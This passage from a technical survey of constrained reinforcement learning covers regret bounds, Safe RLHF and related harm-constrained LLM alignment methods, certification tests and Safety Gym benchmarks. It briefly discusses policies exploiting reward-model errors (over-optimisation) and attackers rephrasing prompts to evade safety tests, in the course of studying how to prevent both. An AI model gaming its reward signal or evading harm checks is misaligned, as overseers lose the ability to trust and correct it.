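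If roadworks raise the fast route's harm from 0.5 to 1 during 100 of the 10,000 episodes, C is 50, which is less than √K = 100. In both cases of the impossibility example, C is 2,000 and grows in proportion to K, so the bound allows the linear losses that no learner can avoid.

Slow drift also makes C large. If the fast route's harm rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 over 10,000 episodes, it differs from the best fixed value by 0.05 on average, so C is 500, although the total movement is only 0.2. Ding and Lavaei, and separately Wei and others, published methods in 2023 that instead assume a bound on this total movement. Their analyses compare the learner with a policy that may change over time but must comply in every episode. This seems better suited to drift, but slack in some episodes may offset violations in others, and regret grows faster with K.

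When the learner knows C, it can use an optimistic linear program like those of Efroni and colleagues, with a larger bonus. NS-SOPS, the first algorithm in the 2024 paper, adds C/N + C/K to the usual bonus of order 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state-action pair. The larger bonus keeps the benchmark policy feasible in the program even if many observed costs were unrepresentative. Summed over visits, the C/N terms come to C times a logarithm for each pair. The 64-cell grid has 7,680 combinations of cell, action and step, so the bound allows each unit of change to add thousands of units of lost reward or constraint violation.

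The algorithm subtracts the bonus from the costs, so overestimating C lets it accept policies with higher costs and raises the bound on violation. If C is underestimated, the violation bound still holds, but the algorithm can exclude the best policy and have higher regret.

If C is unknown, a second algorithm, Lag-FTRL, runs about log₂ K copies of NS-SOPS with guesses for C of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each episode, a master algorithm picks a copy to follow, favouring those that have done well so far. Copies with high guesses can earn more reward by breaking the limit, so the master adds a penalty of order Hm/ρ per unit of estimated excess, which is large enough to cancel any gain from the violation. Setting the penalty requires that a policy with slack exists and that a lower bound on ρ is known.

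Since C also counts changes in rewards, these bounds can be linear in K when only the rewards change, although Qiu and others had already achieved √K in that case. The 2026 paper by Stradi and colleagues removes this weakness for multi-armed bandits, in which each round is a single choice without states. There, C counts only changes in the constraints. The paper assumes one strategy has slack in every round, but the learner doesn't have to know C. With full feedback on the constraints, both regret and strong violation are of order √K + C after K rounds.

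The algorithm uses an ordinary optimistic estimate of which strategies comply, so changing costs may temporarily exclude the best strategy. It therefore always gives every action at least a small probability so that it can return quickly to a strategy that becomes available again. The proof bounds the total loss from these exclusions. According to the paper, unknown constraints work in essentially the same way in MDPs, but its theorems cover only bandits.

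With bandit feedback on the constraints, the learner may not try the best actions often enough to find out that they comply. The algorithm therefore starts with about K^β rounds of uniform exploration, where the designer chooses β. Strong violation is of order K^max{1/2, β} + C, and regret is of order K^β + CK^(1−β). For K = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants, β = ½ gives bounds of 1,100 for violation and 101,000 for regret. With β = ⅔, the regret bound falls to 20,000 but the violation bound rises to 10,100, because the learner spends more rounds on actions that may break the limit.

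## Training language models under a harm constraint

A chatbot should give helpful answers without helping users do harm, and the two goals often conflict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for fitting a language model to human preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined it with safe reinforcement learning by treating harm as a constraint. They describe their work as the first to combine the two.

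This problem is easier than the earlier ones in one respect, because there are no unknown transitions to explore. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. RLHF usually treats a whole response as a single action, which makes an episode one step long. The hard part is defining the reward and the cost, because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness or harm. Developers have to learn both from human judgements.

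### From comparisons to a constrained problem

RLHF starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned to imitate good answers. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt x, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer response y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training then raises the expected reward. Pushing the learned reward as high as possible tends to make responses worse, so the objective also contains a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected value of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) under the new policy π.

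For the constraint, annotators also compare responses by harmfulness, and a cost model c learns from those comparisons. The problem becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where prompts come from a fixed distribution and responses from π.

As *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) notes for a closely related problem, the constraints are linear in π and the regularised objective is strongly convex when written as a minimisation. The problem is therefore convex if we can choose the probability of every response freely. But no computer can store a separate probability for every response, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens. A network instead represents the probabilities through its parameters, and the problem is generally not convex in those parameters.

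### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the convex form to solve for the policy explicitly. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Putting this into the Lagrangian leaves

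L(π, λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_λ is the unique best policy for λ. The dual function is what remains:

D(λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ.

With one constraint, the dual problem is to minimise this function over a single number, λ. Its slope is τ minus the expected cost of π_λ, and its second derivative is the average variance of the cost under π_λ, divided by β. Expected cost therefore falls as λ rises. If the policy for λ = 0 satisfies the constraint, it is the solution. Otherwise, provided some policy has an expected cost strictly below τ, bisection finds the λ at which expected cost equals τ.

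The KL penalty, like the entropy bonus in the two-route problem, ensures that each multiplier has only one best policy, so there is no need to mix policies.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The model can refuse, explain in general terms how locks work, or give full instructions. The reference model gives these responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and costs −2, −1 and 3, and β is 1. A response with a positive cost is harmful, and the expected cost must be at most 0.

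| λ | Refuse | General answer | Full instructions | Expected reward | Expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% | 59% | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 0.312 | 12% | 60% | 28% | 1.16 | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 68% | 15% | 0.99 | −0.56 | 1.19 |
| 0.758 | 23% | 72% | 6% | 0.83 | −1.00 | 1.40 |

The dual function is smallest at λ = 0.312, where the constraint holds with equality. The model still gives full instructions 28% of the time, because the negative costs of refusals and general answers offset the positive costs of these harmful responses. Lowering the limit to −1 reduces their share to 6%.

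No finite multiplier brings that share to zero, since the exponential factor is always positive. A rule against full instructions would leave 13% refusals and 87% general answers, with an expected reward of 0.87. The resulting policy would have a higher expected reward than the one in the last row and cause no harm. The policy in the last row still has a better objective value in the constrained problem because its KL divergence from the reference model is less than half as large.

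Costs also offset each other across prompts. If half of all prompts were harmless questions on which every response had a cost of −1.5, the policy for λ = 0 would meet the limit of 0 while giving lock-picking instructions 59% of the time.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues first require that no response have a positive cost. They then replace this requirement with a limit on the expected cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. Lowering the limit makes harmful responses rarer. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third.

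A limit of 0 only makes sense if 0 separates harmless from harmful responses. Comparisons can't determine where 0 falls, because adding the same constant to the cost of every response leaves all comparisons unchanged. The annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. An extra term in the cost model's loss function pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and the costs of safe ones below it.

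Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

During training, the algorithm alternates between a policy-gradient step on the language model and an update of the multiplier:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ · exp(αλₖJₖ),

where Jₖ is a moving average of the cost minus the limit and α is a step size. This keeps λ positive, but it makes the multiplier slow to recover from small values. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 1, one update raises λ by 0.04 if it stands at 1, and by only 0.0004 if it stands at 0.1.

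The implementation also weights the KL penalty differently from the convex problem. It puts half the penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so the effective weight is β(1 + λ)/2, which grows with the multiplier λ. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore reach the constrained optimum for a penalty weight the designer did not choose.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that readily produced harmful answers. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added successful attacks to the training prompts. The evaluation set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that the training had not used, and a tenth of the attack prompts from each round. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons,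 human judges also rated the final model above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. In the Elo system, which is used in chess, a 200-point lead means winning about three quarters of the time.

This is strong evidence that the whole procedure works on such prompts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the rounds also brought new attack prompts, new annotations, retrained reward and cost models, and a stricter limit. Every conversation was a single question and answer.

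Dai and colleagues came closer to testing the multiplier in a separate experiment, where they trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. GPT-4 judged each of these models worse than Safe RLHF at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. In the convex problem, at least one fixed weight would do as well, because training with the fixed weight λ* gives the constrained optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from the gaps between the tested weights, from how training proceeds, or from differences between GPT-4's judgements and the learned scores. An adaptive multiplier still saves the designer from searching for λ* by hand.

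The learned scores were imperfect. On test data, the three cost models correctly identified the more harmful response in 74% to 76% of pairs. They correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 96% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two, when the data included the attack prompts.

### Constraining the reward to prevent over-optimisation

Moskovitz and others, who also introduced ReLOAD, used a constraint in 2023 to address a different problem, which is that a reward model only approximates what people want. As training raises the learned reward, true quality improves at first and then declines, because the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Their method turns the reward into a constraint, so the policy must reach a target level but gains nothing by exceeding it.

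*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The method first trains policies without a KL penalty and plots their quality, as scored by a more trusted "gold" model, against the learned reward. The learned reward at which quality peaks is called the proxy point. The constrained run then keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while bringing its learned reward to that point.

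For an ideal distribution, this amounts to choosing β. The policy closest to π_ref with a given expected reward is proportional to π_ref · exp(μr) for some multiplier μ, and ordinary RLHF gives the same policy with β = 1/μ. In the lock-picking example, a target reward of 1.3 requires μ = 0.42, or β = 2.4. With several reward models, the multipliers also set the models' relative weights.

The limit is only as good as the estimate of the proxy point, and finding that point requires the trusted judgements that the proxy is meant to replace. A developer may be able to afford these judgements for a few trial runs even if they are too expensive for training.

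### Computing the multiplier before training

Safe RLHF updates the multiplier and the model together, so each multiplier update relies on responses from a model that hasn't finished adapting to the previous multiplier. Huang and colleagues avoid this by minimising the dual function D(λ) before they train the model. D(λ) contains only expectations over the reference model's responses, so they can estimate it from stored samples.

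Their model-based method, MoCAN, has three steps.

- Sample responses from the reference model and record each one's reward and safety score.
- Find the λ* that minimises the dual function on these records.
- Train the language model once on the combined score, with the safety score weighted by λ*.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement-learning phase. The combined score generates the preferences for these pairs. Changing the limit requires a new λ*, but the stored samples remain usable. Training took about 15 hours per model on one graphics card.

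A second method, PECAN, needs no reward or safety model. It trains one language model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. Since the optimal policy has the exponential form, β log(π/π_ref) recovers each score up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, mainly because the two language models had not fitted the preferences perfectly.

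Huang and colleagues express the constraint as a required improvement in average safety over the reference model, so constants that the learned scores leave undetermined don't affect it. They tested how well the dual function predicts a real network's improvement, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF.

| Multiplier λ | Predicted safety improvement | Measured improvement, 95% interval |
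|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions come from the ideal distribution and the measurements from a trained 7-billion-parameter network. The differences between them, which are small, show how far the network departs from the theory. Two predictions lie outside their intervals, and in both cases the network was safer than predicted. At the three largest multipliers, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so a designer with a strict requirement should ask for slightly more than is necessary.

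Strict requirements also need more samples. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed multiplier was too large, probably because small samples miss the reference model's rare, very safe responses, so the dual problem underestimates how much safety a given multiplier achieves.

Because the same cost model supplied the training signal and measured the result in this experiment, the agreement doesn't show whether low-cost responses are harmless. A theorem of Huang and colleagues partly addresses this problem. If the learned reward and safety models have typical errors ε_r and ε_g, the ideal policy loses at most order ε_r in the true objective and order ε_g in true safety. The theorem defines both errors on the reference model's responses, but training makes other responses more common. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, one extra point of combined score multiplies a response's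 odds relative to another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response that the safety model overrates can therefore be too rare in the reference model to affect ε_g much and still become common after training.

### Guarantees for trained networks

A multiplier that is optimal for the ideal distribution may be wrong for a network that can't represent that distribution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to one-shot methods in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, and note that iterative primal-dual methods often fail to converge. Their method keeps updating the multiplier while it trains the network. They bound the loss in the objective and in the constraints, and prove that such dual methods can find an optimal constrained policy up to a parameterisation gap. Like the ε of Paternain and colleagues, this gap reflects how closely the network can approximate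 an arbitrary policy.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025) proves a similar theorem for models that translate questions into database queries. The gap between the constrained problem and its dual depends mainly on the parameterisation gap, and goes to zero when the parameterisation gap does. These results cover neural networks only if training solves the inner optimisation well. Developers also can't easily measure the parameterisation gap of a large model.

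Other proofs apply only to the ideal distribution. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds both the loss in reward and the constraint violation of a DPO-based method. It leaves parameterised policies to future work because they can make the problem non-convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates, as ReLOAD does, and its guarantee applies to the last policy.

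*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) returns to a full constrained MDP with discounting, because people may talk to a model over many turns. The method does not use fitted reward models, and the paper proves that it converges to the global optimum at polynomial rates in the number of policy updates, the length of the sampled conversations and the number of human comparisons.

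Several methods keep the constraint but change how they enforce it:

- Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms*, use logarithmic barriers, penalties that grow without limit as the model approaches the boundary of the permitted set.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the alternating updates of Safe RLHF to models that also process images.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

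It is harder to establish whether large developers use constraints of this kind. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but accounts differ on how Meta combined them. Dai and colleagues cite it as an example of adjusting weights by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe it in one place as a heuristic combination and in another as a method that uses the safety model as a constraint. Neither group mentions a multiplier update or a bound on expected cost in Meta's method.

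### Testing the trained model

Chittepu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the actual network without any assumption about convexity or convergence. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It trains a candidate model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its mean. The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its expected cost:

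mean cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of reserved prompts and t depends on the permitted failure probability δ. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.10. Under a limit of 0, a candidate with a mean cost of −0.2 passes and one with a mean of −0.05 fails.

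By the theorem, the method returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit τ with probability at most δ. As printed, the algorithm compares the cost with 0 instead of τ, so the proof is correct only for τ = 0. Subtracting τ from each cost fixes this. The proof also assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. It further assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

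The probability applies to one run of the whole procedure, so a developer who retrains after each failure and tests again loses the guarantee. If ten candidates lie just above the limit and each is given a fresh test at δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

The guarantee also applies only to the learned cost. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to make 0 the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Its training loss doesn't set that boundary at 0, so a certified cost below 0 is hard to interpret.

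In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the limit. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject a bad model. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. In another experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and one run per limit, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

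HC-RLHF's advantage over Safe RLHF was smaller when an outside judge, GPT-4, compared the responses. Among pairs that the cost model classified as safe, the learned reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher in 70% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and in 92% for a Qwen model of the same size. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF Llama model's response more helpful in 55% of cases and the Safe RLHF model's in 30%. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, although the cost model had classified about 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe.

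## What an expected-cost guarantee says about an agent's safety

In the two-route example, the safe route has reward 0.2 and no harm, the fast route has reward 1 and expected harm 0.5, and expected harm may not exceed 0.2. The optimal policy takes the fast route in 40% of episodes. Its expected harm is exactly 0.2, so it has no regret, no violation and no strong violation. Suppose that harm means a collision, which happens on half of fast trips. Over 10,000 episodes, this compliant policy makes about 4,000 fast trips and causes about 2,000 collisions. If the designer wanted an agent that never collides, a better learning algorithm would not help, because the constraint allows collisions in an average of 20% of episodes.

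### Safety demands and constraint types

People ask several different things of a safe agent, and the theory fits some of them better than others.

| Demand | Type of constraint | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm on average | linear | a cost for each harm |
| A low probability of ever reaching a bad state | linear | a flag in the state |
| Behaviour close to a trusted policy | convex | the trusted policy's visits or action probabilities |
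| No very costly episodes | depends on more than the occupancy measure | the running cost in the state, and a search over thresholds |
| No harm at all | linear, but without slack | knowledge of which actions can lead to harm |

The same expected count can come from very different shares of episodes. Suppose one robot enters a restricted zone in 2% of episodes and stays for ten steps, while another enters in 20% of episodes and leaves after one step. Both spend an expected 0.2 steps per episode in the zone. Adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has already entered lets the designer assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected total cost is then the probability of ever entering during an episode, which is 0.02 for the first robot and 0.2 for the second. The flag doubles the number of states, so ConRL's bound on the number of episodes, which grows with the square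 of the number of states, becomes four times as large.

Closeness to a trusted policy can be measured by the distance between occupancy measures, or by the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits. Both are convex in the occupancy measure. Requiring closeness limits even harms that nobody has listed, because policies with similar occupancy measures have similar expected totals of any cost. The guarantee is weak for rare harms, whose rate may be far below the difference that the constraint permits.

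*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, mentions two possible constraints on costly episodes. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a threshold, and it becomes linear once the state includes the running total cost. The other limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average total cost of the worst α-fraction of episodes.

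CVaR can differ between policies with the same occupancy measure. Take the earlier ten-step episode in a single state, with a cost of 1 for each risky step. An agent that flips one coin per episode, to choose between ten risky steps and none, has an average cost of 10 in its worst tenth of episodes. An agent that flips a coin at every step has the same expected cost of 5, but an average of only 7.7 in its worst tenth. To compute CVaR for a total cost C, one can use the formula

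CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed t, the expression in braces is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged state, so the designer can solve one constrained MDP for each t and keep the best result. But a mixture of policies found for different t can exceed a CVaR limit that each of them meets. With α = 0.1, a policy that always costs 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a policy that costs 10 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. An even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 1.45. The set of policies within a CVaR limit is therefore not convex, and algorithms such as ApproPO, which return mixtures, lose their guarantee.

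### A limit of zero

Requiring an agent never to cause harm means setting the limit on its expected harm to zero. Harm cannot be negative, so no policy can have expected harm strictly below this limit, and the Slater margin ρ is zero. The slack κ of any known safe policy is zero for the same reason. Many of the earlier bounds divide by ρ or κ, so the bound H/ρ on the multipliers, the length of DOPE's baseline phase and the number of samples for strict feasibility all become infinite.

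Bounds can become trivial well before the margin ρ reaches zero. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound on strong violation in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) is trivial for up to 1/ρ⁴ episodes, which is 10,000 episodes for ρ = 0.1 and 100 million for ρ = 0.01. Tightening the limit doesn't help either, because the amount of tightening in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) must be smaller than the margin, and a limit below zero would exclude every policy. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that, without Slater's condition, no method that learns from data collected by another policy can ensure zero violation.

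ConRL and WC-OPS do not need slack, so with a limit of zero their average violation still tends to zero, although it need not reach zero. A finite problem also still has a finite multiplier. In the two-route example with a limit of zero, any harm penalty above 1.6 makes the agent always take the safe route. But the penalty has to exceed the reward gained per unit of harm, and this ratio grows as harm becomes rarer. If the fast route caused harm once in a million trips, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8/10⁻⁶ = 800,000, and a learner would have to find that number from data that contain almost no harm.

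### How much testing a rare harm requires

Suppose an agent completes n episodes without harm. If its true harm rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. For small p, n must therefore be at least about 3/p, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support the claim that its harm rate is below one in a million, the agent therefore needs about three million harm-free episodes. At one minute per episode, a single robot would need 5.7 years to complete them. If one harm occurs during the test, the number of episodes needed rises to about 4.7 million. The policy must stay the same throughout, so every update restarts the count. The test episodes must also resemble those the agent will meet in use.

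A test based on the sample's standard deviation, like the one in HC-RLHF, cannot reduce the number of episodes needed when a harm either happens or doesn't. If no harm occurs in the sample, the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound would be zero whether the sample has ten episodes or ten million.

Learning about rare harms can take much longer than testing a finished policy. ConRL's exploration bonus shrinks as 1/√N, so a state-action pair needs roughly 10¹² visits before its bonus falls to about a millionth. Sharper bounds for rare events would reduce this number, but no statistical method can distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero using a few thousand episodes.

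### Constraints or weighted penalties

Constraints guarantee little about rare harms, but Ray and colleagues give two arguments against subtracting a large penalty from the reward instead. First, a designer cannot translate a safety requirement into the correct penalty before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if it leads to a safe policy in the end.

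In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues provide evidence for the first argument. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised reward and accumulated enormous costs. With a coefficient of 5, it minimised cost and never learned to earn reward.

The second argument is weaker as a defence of constrained methods in general, because stating a requirement as a constraint does not make an algorithm obey it during training. Lagrangian methods often break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting.

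Ray and colleagues also point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. A limit can represent this point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions. This argument suits wear on a motor better than injuries to people, because a designer may want to reduce injuries as far as possible.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

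Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep neural-network policies close to the limit throughout training. Each update solves a small optimisation problem:

maximise the predicted gain in reward
subject to predicted cost ≤ the limit, and average KL divergence from the current policy ≤ δ.

The second condition defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be useful. CPO predicts a new policy's cost from the cost advantage of each action, which is the extra future cost of taking that action once before returning to the current policy. It averages these advantages over the states the current policy visits. The prediction is wrong to the extent that the new policy visits different states, and the trust region limits that difference.

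This argument gives a worst-case bound for every update:

cost of the new policy ≤ limit + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, that is 140, although a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 after discounting. The bound explains why small steps are safer, but at these values it guarantees nothing. It also assumes exact averages, which training has to estimate from samples.

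A primal-dual method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, whereas CPO calculates a new one each time. If an update has broken the limit and no policy in the trust region meets it, CPO temporarily ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most.

In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept costs near the limit in every environment. The primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. With this baseline, the four-legged robot's costs in the circle task rose sharply after about 350 updates, once it had learned to run, because the multiplier could not increase quickly enough. Starting from a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler, point-like agent within the limit on both of its tasks but could greatly reduce its reward.

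### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared benchmark of 18 simulated tasks with constraints. A point-like robot, a car or a four-legged "Doggo" must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods, which add an adaptive penalty to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that limit the size of each policy update. Each episode had 1,000 steps. Every step with an unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1, and the constraint limited the expected total cost per episode to 25. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

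| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods mostly kept within it, which contradicts the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments had used to tighten the constraint. This probably matters less, because CPO had nearly complied on the earlier tasks without the predictor.

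The Lagrangian methods lost most of their reward by complying. On the Doggo tasks, the scaled return was 0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian, although the unconstrained algorithms had learned to walk and complete tasks. Compliance was also a modest achievement, because a limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues used three random seeds and tuned the settings by hand, so small differences between methods mean little.

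They argued that benchmarks should report the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies evaluate only the final policy. Benchmarks now cover more tasks. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym, and *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) applies safe reinforcement learning to practical problems in operations research. The old algorithms are still the usual baselines, and those in *CSPO* (2026) include CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

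### Recent results, including a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested ten existing algorithms and their own with a limit of zero on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym. They measured the share of episodes without an unsafe event, and also a "safe reward" that counts every episode with an unsafe event as zero. The table shows some of the results for two tasks. In Point Goal a robot has to reach goals among many hazards, and in Hopper Velocity a one-legged robot has to respect a speed limit.

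| Method | Point Goal, safe episodes | Point Goal, safe reward | Hopper Velocity, safe episodes | Hopper Velocity, safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 100% | 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 58% | 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 60% | 72 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 100% | 880 |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | 88% | −2.2 | 100% | 4.2 |

On the four tasks that involve reaching goals or pushing objects, no method completed more than 93% of episodes safely. The safest methods also tended to earn negative rewards, which means much of their safety came from failing at the task. The scores come from the last 50 training episodes for each of five seeds. The policies were still choosing actions partly at random then, and they might do better with less randomness. Even a perfect record over those 250 episodes would only be evidence that the unsafe rate is below about 1.2%.

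Wagner and colleagues explain why CPO performs poorly when the cost limit is zero. In their example, the agent can move to a second state, where it earns its reward and then chooses between a safe and a harmful action. The best policy goes there and acts safely. CPO reduces cost as fast as it can, which here means avoiding the second state, so the agent never becomes more likely to go there than it was at the start. If that probability was 50%, the agent earns at most half the attainable reward.

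Lagrangian methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. Each update changes the multiplier in proportion to the cost minus the limit. Since the cost is never negative, the multiplier can rise but never fall. An agent that causes many collisions early in training therefore keeps a high penalty even after it has become skilful, and may remain too cautious.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. The rest of the update can improve reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP with zero-cost policies, an ideal version converges to zero cost and to the best reward among those policies. The practical version uses estimated gradients and has no such guarantee.

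They also raised the limit to 15 for the older algorithms. On the easier tasks, the agents caused more harm without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

Two papers from 2026 report some better figures. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, the CCPO algorithm breaks the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two of four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with returns close to those of the best baselines. An episode can contain an unsafe event without breaking a positive limit, so this rate is comparable with the table only if the limit is zero. It is also up to 5,000 times higher than one in a million. *SteinGate*, which focuses particularly on the tail of the cost distribution, kept costs close to the limit in its own tests, while CPO and RCPO often stayed near or above it during training.

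### When the cost signal is wrong

In Safety Gym, the simulator reports every unsafe interaction correctly. A deployed agent depends on sensors, rules or a learned model, any of which can miss harm. If the cost signal in the two-route example records only half of the fast route's harm, the agent estimates an expected harm of 0.25 per fast trip. It then takes the fast route 80% of the time and causes expected harm of 0.4, twice the limit, although the recorded harm meets the limit.

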